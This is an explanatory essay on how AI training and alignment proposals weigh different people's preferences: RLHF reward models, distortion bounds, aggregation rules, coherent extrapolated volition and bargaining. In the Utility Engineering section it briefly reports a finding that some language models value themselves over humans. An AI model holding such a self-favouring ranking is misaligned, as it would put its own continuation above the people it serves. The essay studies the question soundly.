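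We could ask patients to value their own health instead. If Dan puts his at 0.3, his five years add 1.5 QALYs. But this can work against people who have adapted to an illness. If the public values a disability at 0.4 and the people who have it value it at 0.8, a complete cure gains 0.6 QALYs a year by the public's values and only 0.2 by theirs. Switching to their values would make extending their lives count for twice as much and curing them for a third as much.

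## What comparisons are hidden in AI trained on many people's preferences?

Health economists state their exchange rate between people, counting the distance from being dead to full health as 1 for everyone. Developers of language models also combine many people's preferences, but their exchange rate comes from a statistical formula, and they rarely state it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the response they prefer from two responses to the same prompt. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model that scores responses, then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. Utility here represents how strongly a person prefers one response to another.

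### Where rewards get their zero and unit

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If responses a and b have rewards r(a) and r(b), the probability that someone chooses a is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make people's actual choices most probable, so if 73% of people choose a over b, the fitted gap is 1.

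The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. We can add 100 to the rewards of all the responses to a prompt without changing any prediction, so a reward of −2 doesn't mean a response is bad. We could also add 100 for one prompt and 5 for another, so we can't learn from people's choices whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the best answer to another.

The unit depends on how noisily people choose. Suppose person i chooses a over b with probability

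1 / (1 + exp(−β_i·(u_i(a) − u_i(b))))

where u_i is that person's utility and β_i measures how consistently they choose what they prefer. If Ann picks a 73% of the time, her β could be 1 and her utility gap 1, or her β could be 2 and her gap a half. Her choices are the same in both cases, so we can compare her gap with Ben's only if we know how their β's compare.

Theoretical models of pooled training usually assume that the β's are equal. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use one β for everybody, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives all annotators the same noise. Assuming equal β's compares utilities between people, much as Edgeworth did when he treated everyone's just-noticeable steps as equal. It implies that someone who chooses inconsistently because she is tired cares less about the answer.

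*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model in which each annotator has a separate β, but β measures how closely an annotator's choices follow a single underlying reward, so someone who consistently prefers the opposite of what that reward favors would look careless.

### Sixty per cent against forty

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A by 0.1 and 40% prefer response B by 3, measured on a true common scale. B's average utility is then higher by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 1.14. If we collect one choice from each of a very large number of people, the result depends on β:

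| Consistency | First group choosing A | Second group choosing A | Everyone choosing A | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 52% | 5% | 33% | B |
| β = 10 | 73% | 0% | 44% | B |
| β = 20 | 88% | 0% | 53% | A |
| No errors | 100% | 0% | 60% | A |

Everyone's utilities are the same in every row. When choices are noisy, people in the first group pick B almost half the time because they hardly care, while people in the second group nearly always pick B. The count therefore reflects how strongly people feel. When nobody makes errors, a preference of 0.1 counts as much as a preference of 3, so the result is a majority vote. A developer who gets annotators to choose more carefully could therefore make the winning response worse on average.

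The groups may also differ in consistency. If β is 20 for the first group and 1 for the second, A gets 55% of the choices and wins.

Even when B wins, its fitted reward is too low. With β = 1, the fitted gap is 0.69 instead of 1.14, because the probability of choosing B can't exceed 100%, however strongly someone prefers it. The same data would result if everyone preferred B by 0.69.

Sometimes the data don't show which response has the higher average utility. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 1.4 and 40% prefer B by 3. With β = 1, choices split evenly, although B's average is higher by 0.36. If we swap the names of the responses, choices still split evenly, but now A has the higher average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this problem arises whenever the probability of choosing a response isn't a linear function of the utility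 gap. It reports that two comparisons from each person can be enough to solve the problem under some conditions, and that the time someone takes to answer may also reveal how strongly they feel. But using either to compare people still requires assuming that one person's noise or speed means the same as another's.

Asking annotators for scores instead of choices doesn't avoid the comparison either. *PEBS* (2026) notes that some annotators use only part of a scale from 0 to 100, some stretch it, and some start from a different baseline. A model fitted to their pooled scores describes an average annotator who may not match any real one.

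### What pooled training ranks by

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people disagree and the training data don't record who made each choice, a reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons each response wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and no restrictions on the rewards. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to Zermelo's work, which long predates language models.

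The Borda count violates Arrow's independence condition, and this affects reward models too. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes errors:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, but if we leave out C, A beats B 60% to 40%. C might just be a clumsier wording of B, and language models produce many such near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives a response less weight when the data contain others like it, but someone has to decide which responses are alike.

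They also point out that developers often record only the majority's choice for each pair. A majority of 51% then counts as much as one of 99%, and the fitted rewards rank responses by how many of these pairwise votes they win. A real reward model scores all responses with the same limited set of parameters, so it can't fit every comparison perfectly. It can even violate the Pareto principle by giving a lower score to a response that everyone prefers.

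Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the effect on minorities with an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' choices teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and greatly harms those who need it. If 80% of users prefer leaving it out by 0.1 and 20% prefer including it by 3, then 80% of choices favour leaving it out when people choose without errors, as Siththaranjan and colleagues assume. With errors at β = 1, 57% of choices favour including it.

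They prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from error-free choices. Pooled training does recover the order if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. That condition fails here because information about the grant divides people much more than other content does. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, which is the utility monster problem again.

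### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by *distortion*, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of what was possible. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the number of people is unlimited, and they study one prompt at a time. If each person makes one choice and there are enough possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

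(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

They also prove that the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this number if training can change the language model freely.

| β | How often people choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more consistently, for the same reason that B lost to A earlier. The proof uses a population whose choices can't be used to identify the best response. Let β be 5, and suppose that 2.5% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0. The rest give the special response 0 and all others 0.01. The first group nearly always chooses the special response, and everyone else chooses against it slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel out,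 so choices between any two responses split evenly. The special response has an average utility of about 0.025 and the others about 0.01, but no method can identify the special one.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It skips the rewards and looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average in pairwise choices. It keeps the guarantee when the trained model must stay close to the original one, as developers usually require. Under that requirement, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, and it can be unlimited if developers pair up responses unfavourably.

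These bounds depend on where zero is, even though the sum rule doesn't. If we add 1 to everyone's utility for every response, the averages in the example become about 1.025 and 1.01. The special response is still better by the same amount and people still make the same choices, but the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.015. With negative averages, the ratio no longer measures how well a method does. If the best possible average is −1 and a method's average is −2, its distortion is 0.5, which is lower than the 1 an optimal method would get.

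A low distortion for the whole population can also hide a bad result for a smaller group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap, by letting the model respond differently to different groups. They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated choice from each person for training and separate ratings to measure welfare. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. (The test treats equal ratings as equal utilities, although people may use the scale differently.)

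Giving different users different responses can make an exchange rate between their utilities unnecessary, because nobody has to lose for someone else to gain. Suppose half of the users value two responses at 1 and 0, and the other half value them at 0 and 1. Giving everyone the same mixture of the two responses yields an average utility of 0.5, whatever the mixture. Giving each half its favourite raises the average to 1.

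### Adding, multiplying or taking the lowest reward

When everyone has to share one policy, we can still fit a separate reward for each group and then choose how to combine the rewards. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equally large groups. The first values responses A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the second values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. If we pool the groups' choices, every pair splits evenly and we can't identify B as the compromise. If we fit separate rewards, maximizing either their product or their minimum selects B. The utilitarian rule, which adds the rewards, ranks all three responses equally.

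The product requires positive numbers, but the sign of a fitted reward is arbitrary. Zhong and colleagues therefore add a constant C₀ to every reward, large enough to make them all positive. They acknowledge that different values of C₀ can lead to different policies, although the constant cancels out of every choice probability. Suppose the fitted rewards for two groups are 2 and −0.5 for response X, and 0.5 and 0.4 for response Y:

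| Adjustment | X | Y | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to both groups | 3, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.4 | X | Y | Y |
| Add 10 to both groups | 12, 9.5 | 10.5, 10.4 | X | Y | X |
| Add 1 to the first group and 3 to the second | 3, 2.5 | 1.5, 3.4 | X | X | X |
| Triple the second group's rewards, then add 2 to both | 4, 0.5 | 2.5, 3.2 | Y | Y | Y |

The first three rows fit the groups' choices equally well. The sum gives the same answer in all three, but the minimum and the product don't. In the last row, the second group chooses more consistently, and the sum gives a different answer. That change is a mistake if the group only became more careful, but not if it cares three times as much.

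Zhong and colleagues set the unit by using the same noise in every group's choice formula. Their zero comes from how the model represents responses. Each response is described by a list of numbers, and a group's reward is a weighted sum of those numbers plus C₀, so a response described entirely by zeros would be equally good for every group. People's choices don't support that comparison of levels. Adding a fixed amount to each number in every description would leave the choice probabilities unchanged but could shift the groups' levels by different amounts.

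Related methods face the same problem. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), which is about whose feedback to collect, adds a small fixed amount to each group's utility before applying a curve that favours worse-off groups. The amount affects how much priority those groups get, as the level of the worst possible life did for prioritarians. *Projection Optimization* (2025) covers a family of rules ranging from the sum to the minimum, and notes that they respect the Pareto principle when rewards are positive.

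The choice of rule may also matter less in practice than in theory. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a system that predicted how each member of a group would score a statement, then picked statements by the mean, minimum or product of those scores. If the system had worked as intended, the statement picked by the mean should have received the highest average rating from people, but the experiment didn't show the predicted effects.

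### How many lives equal one life?

A trained language model may also rank outcomes that affect different people. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used forced choices to measure such rankings in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 or a ceramic coffee mug, and asked each model to answer only "A" or "B" when offered two of them. They asked about each selected pair twenty times, ten times in each order. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that the probability of choosing x over y is

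Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92% of the choices that the researchers had held back for testing. For a simulated model that answered at random, the figure was 50%.

Utilities of this kind give exchange rates between people's lives. If a model is equally likely to choose saving ten people in one country or saving one person in another, the two outcomes have the same utility, and the exchange rate is ten to one. The rate depends only on how the model ranks the outcomes, so the arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale don't affect it.

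The ranking belongs to the model, as a moral observer's ranking did in Harsanyi's theorem. It doesn't measure how much the people involved would gain, and it could be prejudiced. Mazeika and colleagues argue that such results show that language models have values in a meaningful sense, and report that some models value themselves over humans. I think the evidence that models answer coherently is good, but the evidence about how they value lives is weaker. Many pairs in a varied list are easy, so a utility function can predict most choices and still be unreliable about two similar groups of people. A model can't answer that the lives are equal, and if it always picks the first option, averaging over both orders of the options makes it look indifferent. A consistent preference may also come from guesses about facts. A model might favour people in a poor country because it assumes that nobody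 else will help them.

### Weights for heart transplants

Researchers can also ask people directly about the goals of a system. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) does this for the allocation of donor hearts in the United States. Participants compared the overall results of possible policies, including survival after transplants, deaths on the waiting list and equity, rather than choosing between patients. After each participant had answered about 40 questions, an algorithm had estimated how much weight they gave to each goal.

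Zilberstein and colleagues then searched for a policy that scored well on the participants' combined weights. By that measure, the current policy achieves 66% of the best result possible with hindsight, and the new one achieves 95%.

The unit of each person's weights is arbitrary, so the researchers have to pick a scale. They use two. One makes each person's weights add up to 1, as Warke did for the friends choosing an exhibition, and the other makes the squares of the weights add up to 1. The two are equivalent for one person, but can disagree once we add people together. Suppose Ann cares only about survival, and Ben cares equally about survival and equity. Policy P scores 1 point higher than policy Q on survival and 2.7 points lower on equity:

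| What adds up to 1 | Ann's weights | Ben's weights | P's advantage for Ann | P's advantage for Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | −0.85 | 0.15 |
| Their squares | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1 | −1.20 | −0.20 |

P wins on the first scale and Q on the second. Ben has more influence on the second scale because he cares about two goals instead of one. Asking him more questions about his own preferences wouldn't tell us whether he should have that extra influence.

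## How could an AI system's values be chosen for everyone?

When developers train a chatbot on pooled choices, a statistical formula sets how much weight each person's preferences get, and nobody has to defend those weights. Some writers have asked what rule we would want if a far more capable system acted on behalf of everyone. In this section, utility represents preferences about whole futures, including what happens to other people. Some people want others to suffer.

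### A score between 0 and 1

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes a normalised sum. His system first observes people without acting and learns a model of each of them. It then shows possible futures to the modelled people, asks each one for a score between 0 and 1, and chooses actions that lead to a high average score. Hibbard compares the limits of 0 and 1 to one person, one vote. He admits there is no rigorous basis for adding such numbers, but he argues that if we can't combine people's values, a powerful system can serve only one person, who would then be a dictator.

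Several details prevent the system from raising the average in ways nobody wants. It judges the future by people's present values, so it gains nothing by altering people to make them easier to please. It counts only people who are alive now, so it has no reason to create new people who are easily satisfied. Anyone who dies stays in the average with a score of 0. Suppose three people give a future scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for an average of 0.60. If the system left out the dead, the third person's death would raise the average to 0.85. Because that person's score becomes 0 instead, the average falls to 0.57.

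But 0 is also the lowest score anyone can give, so no future can rank below being dead. Someone who would rather die than live in agony can't express that preference in her scores, and easing her agony wouldn't raise the score if she still preferred death. Health economists would face the same problem if they raised every negative value to zero.

Hibbard also considers maximin, but someone who can never be satisfied, or who has died, would keep the lowest score low whatever the system did for everyone else. He settles on a compromise, a curve that gives more weight to gains at low scores. Since no score is negative, the curve avoids the problem prioritarians have with negative utilities.

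Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) model an AI government in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* They likewise assume that everyone's utility lies between two positive limits, and they use one formula that gives the average, the product or the minimum, depending on a single parameter. The limits keep products well defined, but the choice of limits can change which option the product favours. Suppose one option puts Ann at the lower limit and Ben at the upper one, and another puts both 40% of the way up. With limits of 1 and 2, the products are 2 and 1.96, so the unequal option wins. With limits of 1 and 101, they are 101 and 1,681, so the equal option wins. The average favours the unequal option in both cases.

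### What people would want if they knew more

People's present values may rest on ignorance or confusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches the dangers of advanced AI, proposed in 2004 that a system should instead follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online reference entry he helped write, describes this as roughly what existing people would want if they knew everything the system knew, could consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. For example, you extrapolate a friend's volition if she asks for orange juice, you find only lemonade, and you bring her the lemonade because you think she would want it if she knew there was no orange juice.

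"Coherent" means that the system acts only where these improved wishes largely agree. For example, it should stop a rogue machine from turning people into paperclips, which nearly everyone would want, but it shouldn't decide pizza toppings, since people would still disagree about them. Yudkowsky doesn't recommend the idea for anyone's first attempt at an advanced system, because it would be very hard to implement correctly.

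Arbital says the result need not follow a majority vote, because a few people with strong wishes can outweigh many with weak ones. For example, a minority who care deeply about animals should be able to protect them if hardly anyone else gains much from hurting them. This requires comparing how strongly different people want things, and knowing more facts doesn't give us a common scale for that comparison.

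The entry suggests a "parliamentary model", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised for weighing rival moral theories. Each person has a delegate, and all delegates have the same total influence but can use more of it on the decisions their person cares about most. Equal influence is a kind of normalisation, because someone who cares intensely about everything gets no more influence than someone who cares mildly about everything.

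Someone also has to decide who gets a delegate. The Arbital entry proposes everyone now alive, because that boundary is simple and these are the people who could object to being left out. Delegates can still speak up for animals or future generations if the people they represent care about them. A commenter replies that some people would defend other boundaries. A rich person might want weight in proportion to present influence, and a parent of many children might want weight for future generations. Equal weights would also greatly reduce some powerful people's influence, which may not be the best way to avoid a conflict with them.

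### Bargaining from a fallback

In bargaining theory, a *disagreement point* is the outcome if people fail to agree. Nash's solution is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of everyone's gains over that point. Suppose Ann and Ben can divide 100 units of money, and each person's utility equals the amount they receive. If both get 0 without an agreement, they maximise x(100 − x), where x is Ann's share, and each gets 50. If Ann would instead end up at −60, they maximise (x + 60)(100 − x):

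| Fallback (Ann, Ben) | Ann's share | Ben's share | Gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| −60, 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| −60, −10 | 25 | 75 | 85 |

Like the product rule for pleasures, this method needs no shared unit. It doesn't need a natural zero either, because it measures each person's gain from the fallback. The gains are never negative, because nobody has to accept an agreement that leaves them worse off than the fallback.

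However, Ann gets less in the second row because she has more to lose, which gives Ben a reason to threaten her. In the third row, he threatens to do something that would leave Ann worse off by 60 and himself by 10. He gets 75 instead of 50, and he doesn't have to carry out the threat if they reach an agreement. In this example, Ben gains from making a threat whenever carrying it out would hurt Ann more than him.

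The designers of an AI system could prevent this by fixing the fallback themselves, for example as an equal division of resources or as whatever would happen if nobody built the system. A commenter on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* suggests the second option, so that the system leaves nobody worse off in expectation. Another commenter objects that a kidnapper would be worse off if the system freed his captive, while the captive would be no worse off if it did nothing. Using the existing situation as the fallback therefore protects whatever people have already gained by force.

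Leaving nobody worse off can also conflict with Harsanyi's premises. In an example from the same discussion, one agent wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another with staples. Without an AI system they would fight, and each would have a 30% chance of winning. If the system chose paperclips, the second agent's chance would fall from 30% to zero. Tossing a coin would give each 50%, so a system that must leave neither worse off has to prefer the coin toss to either outcome for certain. As with Diamond's coin toss for the dose, expected utility theory doesn't allow this preference. The agents could instead toss a coin first and then build whichever system wins. The commenter who gave the example finds this unsatisfying, because the agents settle the compromise themselves and the resulting system wants only paperclips or only staples.

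### The bargaining power of people who want others harmed

Bostrom's parliament also has a fallback, an imaginary lottery. The delegates negotiate as if it would settle the vote, with each person's chance of winning proportional to their share of the votes. This protects minorities, because the delegates treat even a small group as having some chance of getting its way.

It also gives power to anyone who wants other people to suffer, as Thomas Cederborg argued in 2023 in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. Yudkowsky agreed, and added a note to the Arbital entry with a simple calculation. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, compared with nothing. If the other 99% would choose heaven, the fallback is worth

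0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to each of them. That is slightly worse than nothing, so they would give up the whole future to avoid it.

In Cederborg's example, a few fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer. Here is a version with 999 heretics and one fanatic, each on their own scale:

| Future | Each heretic | The fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| What the heretics want | 1 | 0 |
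| Lesser punishment | −400 | 0.5 |
| Maximum punishment | −1,000,000 | 1 |

If a randomly selected person got to choose, each heretic's utility would average about −999 and the fanatic's would average 0.001. Everyone therefore prefers the lesser punishment to this fallback. The lesser punishment can be arbitrarily horrible, provided the system can find a far worse one to serve as the maximum.

In the example, the delegates *could* agree on the lesser punishment, but they might reach a better deal. The fanatic would accept any chance above 0.2% of the lesser punishment, because he prefers that to the fallback. If we allow such lotteries and maximise the product of everyone's gains, the heretics get the future they want, except for a 0.45% chance of the lesser punishment. Their utility still averages about −0.8, so one person in a thousand has made the future worse than nothing for everyone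 else.

A normalised sum can fail here as well. If the heretics give the maximum punishment a score of 0 and the future they want a score of 1, each of them gives the lesser punishment 0.9996. The lesser punishment then totals 999.1, against 999.0 for the future they want, because the fanatic's gain of 0.5 outweighs 999 losses of 0.0004. If the numbers in the table were already on a common scale, the plain sum would reject the lesser punishment by about 400,000 points. The normalised sum fails only because normalisation shrinks the heretics' suffering to fit between 0 and 1, as it did with Ann's agony and Ben's annoyance.

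Even on a true common scale, the plain sum would favour punishing the heretics if there were enough fanatics or their wishes were strong enough.

### Leaving out malice

Harsanyi wanted the sum to exclude antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill between people, so it can't oblige anyone to help one person hurt another. The sum would leave out the fanatic's wish to see heretics suffer but still give his comfort the same weight as anyone else's.

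Excluding malicious preferences conflicts with the Pareto principle, at least if that principle covers all of people's preferences. Suppose Ann and Ben hate each other and both have a comfort level of 5. A feud would lower each person's comfort by 2 points, but each would get 4 points of satisfaction from the other's loss. They both prefer the feud, by 7 to 5. If the system ignores that satisfaction, the feud scores 3 for each of them, so the system would keep the peace against both their wishes. I think Harsanyi should accept this result, but he would then have to apply the Pareto principle in his theorem only to preferences that have passed a moral test.

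Antisocial preferences can also be hard to identify. A worker's resentment of a colleague's higher pay could be envy or a fair complaint about injustice. Excluding such preferences is harder to justify if utility means felt well-being, because a sadist's pleasure may feel as good as anyone else's.

Cederborg suggests that the system ignore any preference about a person, say Steve, unless the preference shows concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of the system counting it. The fanatic's delegate could then no longer bargain by threatening punishment. But the rule might not protect Steve from an inquisitor who is sincerely concerned for his well-being and wants to torture him to save his soul, or from a developer who wants to build on his land and has no preference about Steve himself.

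The Arbital entry has a separate procedure in case most people are selfish even after extrapolation. The system would first work out what everyone would want. The project's contributors, represented by their extrapolated wishes, could then approve or reject the result, but not edit it. If they rejected it, the system would start again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would lead them to act without any concern for others if they had unchecked power. If the contributors rejected that result too, the system would shut down. Yudkowsky defends this by arguing that someone who sees nothing wrong with acting unilaterally can't complain when others unilaterally leave him out. That answers the selfish person's objection, but it doesn't explain why everyone else should give the contributors a veto.

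We can't ask a clever system to choose the best procedure. In a discussion of his later post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg argues that people disagree about how to deal with disagreement, so there is no technical answer for the system to find. The instructions we gave it for choosing would already amount to a procedure.

### Standards for particular roles

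Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the aim of fitting one powerful system to humanity's combined preferences. They would rather have many systems, each following standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. A good general assistant, for example, would respect its user's values but refuse to help the user harm others. When the user faced a hard choice, it would not pretend to know which option was better for them.

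In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. If we just add up these preferences, the writers who hold the copyrights lose out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that we might give copyright holders a veto, either out of respect for their claims or because everyone would favour a veto after thinking through the pros and cons. When judging harm, we might give more weight to the views of the people most at risk, who often also know more about it.

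They also argue that developers already use standards to some extent. In RLHF, developers typically ask people whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they personally like it. Constitutional AI trains a model to follow written principles, and collective constitutional AI lets members of the public contribute to them. Following a principle such as "be harmless" doesn't require comparing one user's utility with another's. But people disagree about what is harmful, and pooling their judgements can still override a minority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators don't notice some form of discrimination, a model trained on their answers will almost certainly cause harm.

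I think this approach works best when different people can use different systems, or when one system can treat them differently. But a hospital system with one dose of painkiller left still has to choose between Ann and Ben, and any standard for that choice implies something about whose gain counts for more. A veto for copyright holders means that no number of disappointed readers can outweigh one writer. Negotiated standards also depend on the disagreement point, because people who can do well without an agreement have less reason to compromise.

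Baum and Slavkovik (2025) make a related criticism in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They distinguish moral aggregation, which combines different values or moral considerations into one judgement, from social aggregation, which combines the views of different people. They argue that developers who hope to avoid taking a moral position by using social aggregation only move the moral decisions elsewhere, often where they are hard to see. Hibbard's limits of 0 and 1 are an example, since they look like a technical detail but determine how much agony can count.

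### Systems that are unsure what is better

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applies Arrhenius's population theorems to AI systems. He thinks they matter for any system that makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as one that allocates doctors' time and so affects how long people live and how many children they have. Even if a system learns its objective from human feedback, a complete ranking of outcomes must still violate at least one of the theorems' conditions.

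Mixing the rival objectives does not help either. Suppose we score a population by its total well-being plus ten billion times its average. Ten billion people at 100 then score 2 trillion, while two trillion people at 1 score 2.01 trillion. The average matters a lot while the population is small, but the total dominates the score as the population grows, which leads back to the repugnant conclusion.

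Eckersley proposes making the objective itself uncertain. The system could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or it could assign probabilities, such as a 70% chance that A is better than B. He proves that if the system uses unranked pairs, it must leave at least two of the comparisons in any circle of populations unranked. In the earlier circle, P was at least as good as Q, Q as R, R as S, and S as T, while T was better than P. Suppose we leave only R and S unranked. The remaining comparisons still lead from S to T, then to P, Q and R, so S is better than R. That contradicts the demand that R be at least as good as S, so we have to leave another pair unranked too.

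This removes the contradiction but weakens the theorem's requirements. The theorem required R to be at least as good as S, while Eckersley's system only avoids ranking R below S.

The system also has to do something when it can't rank its options. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and looking for an option that is clearly better, but thinks none is ideal. Doing nothing has consequences, and may be one of the options the system can't rank. If the system asks a person, the same theorems apply to that person, and a series of reasonable-looking answers can still lead through the same cycle of options. If it chooses at random, a series of switches between unranked options can also leave people plainly worse off, as it could with a range of exchange rates.
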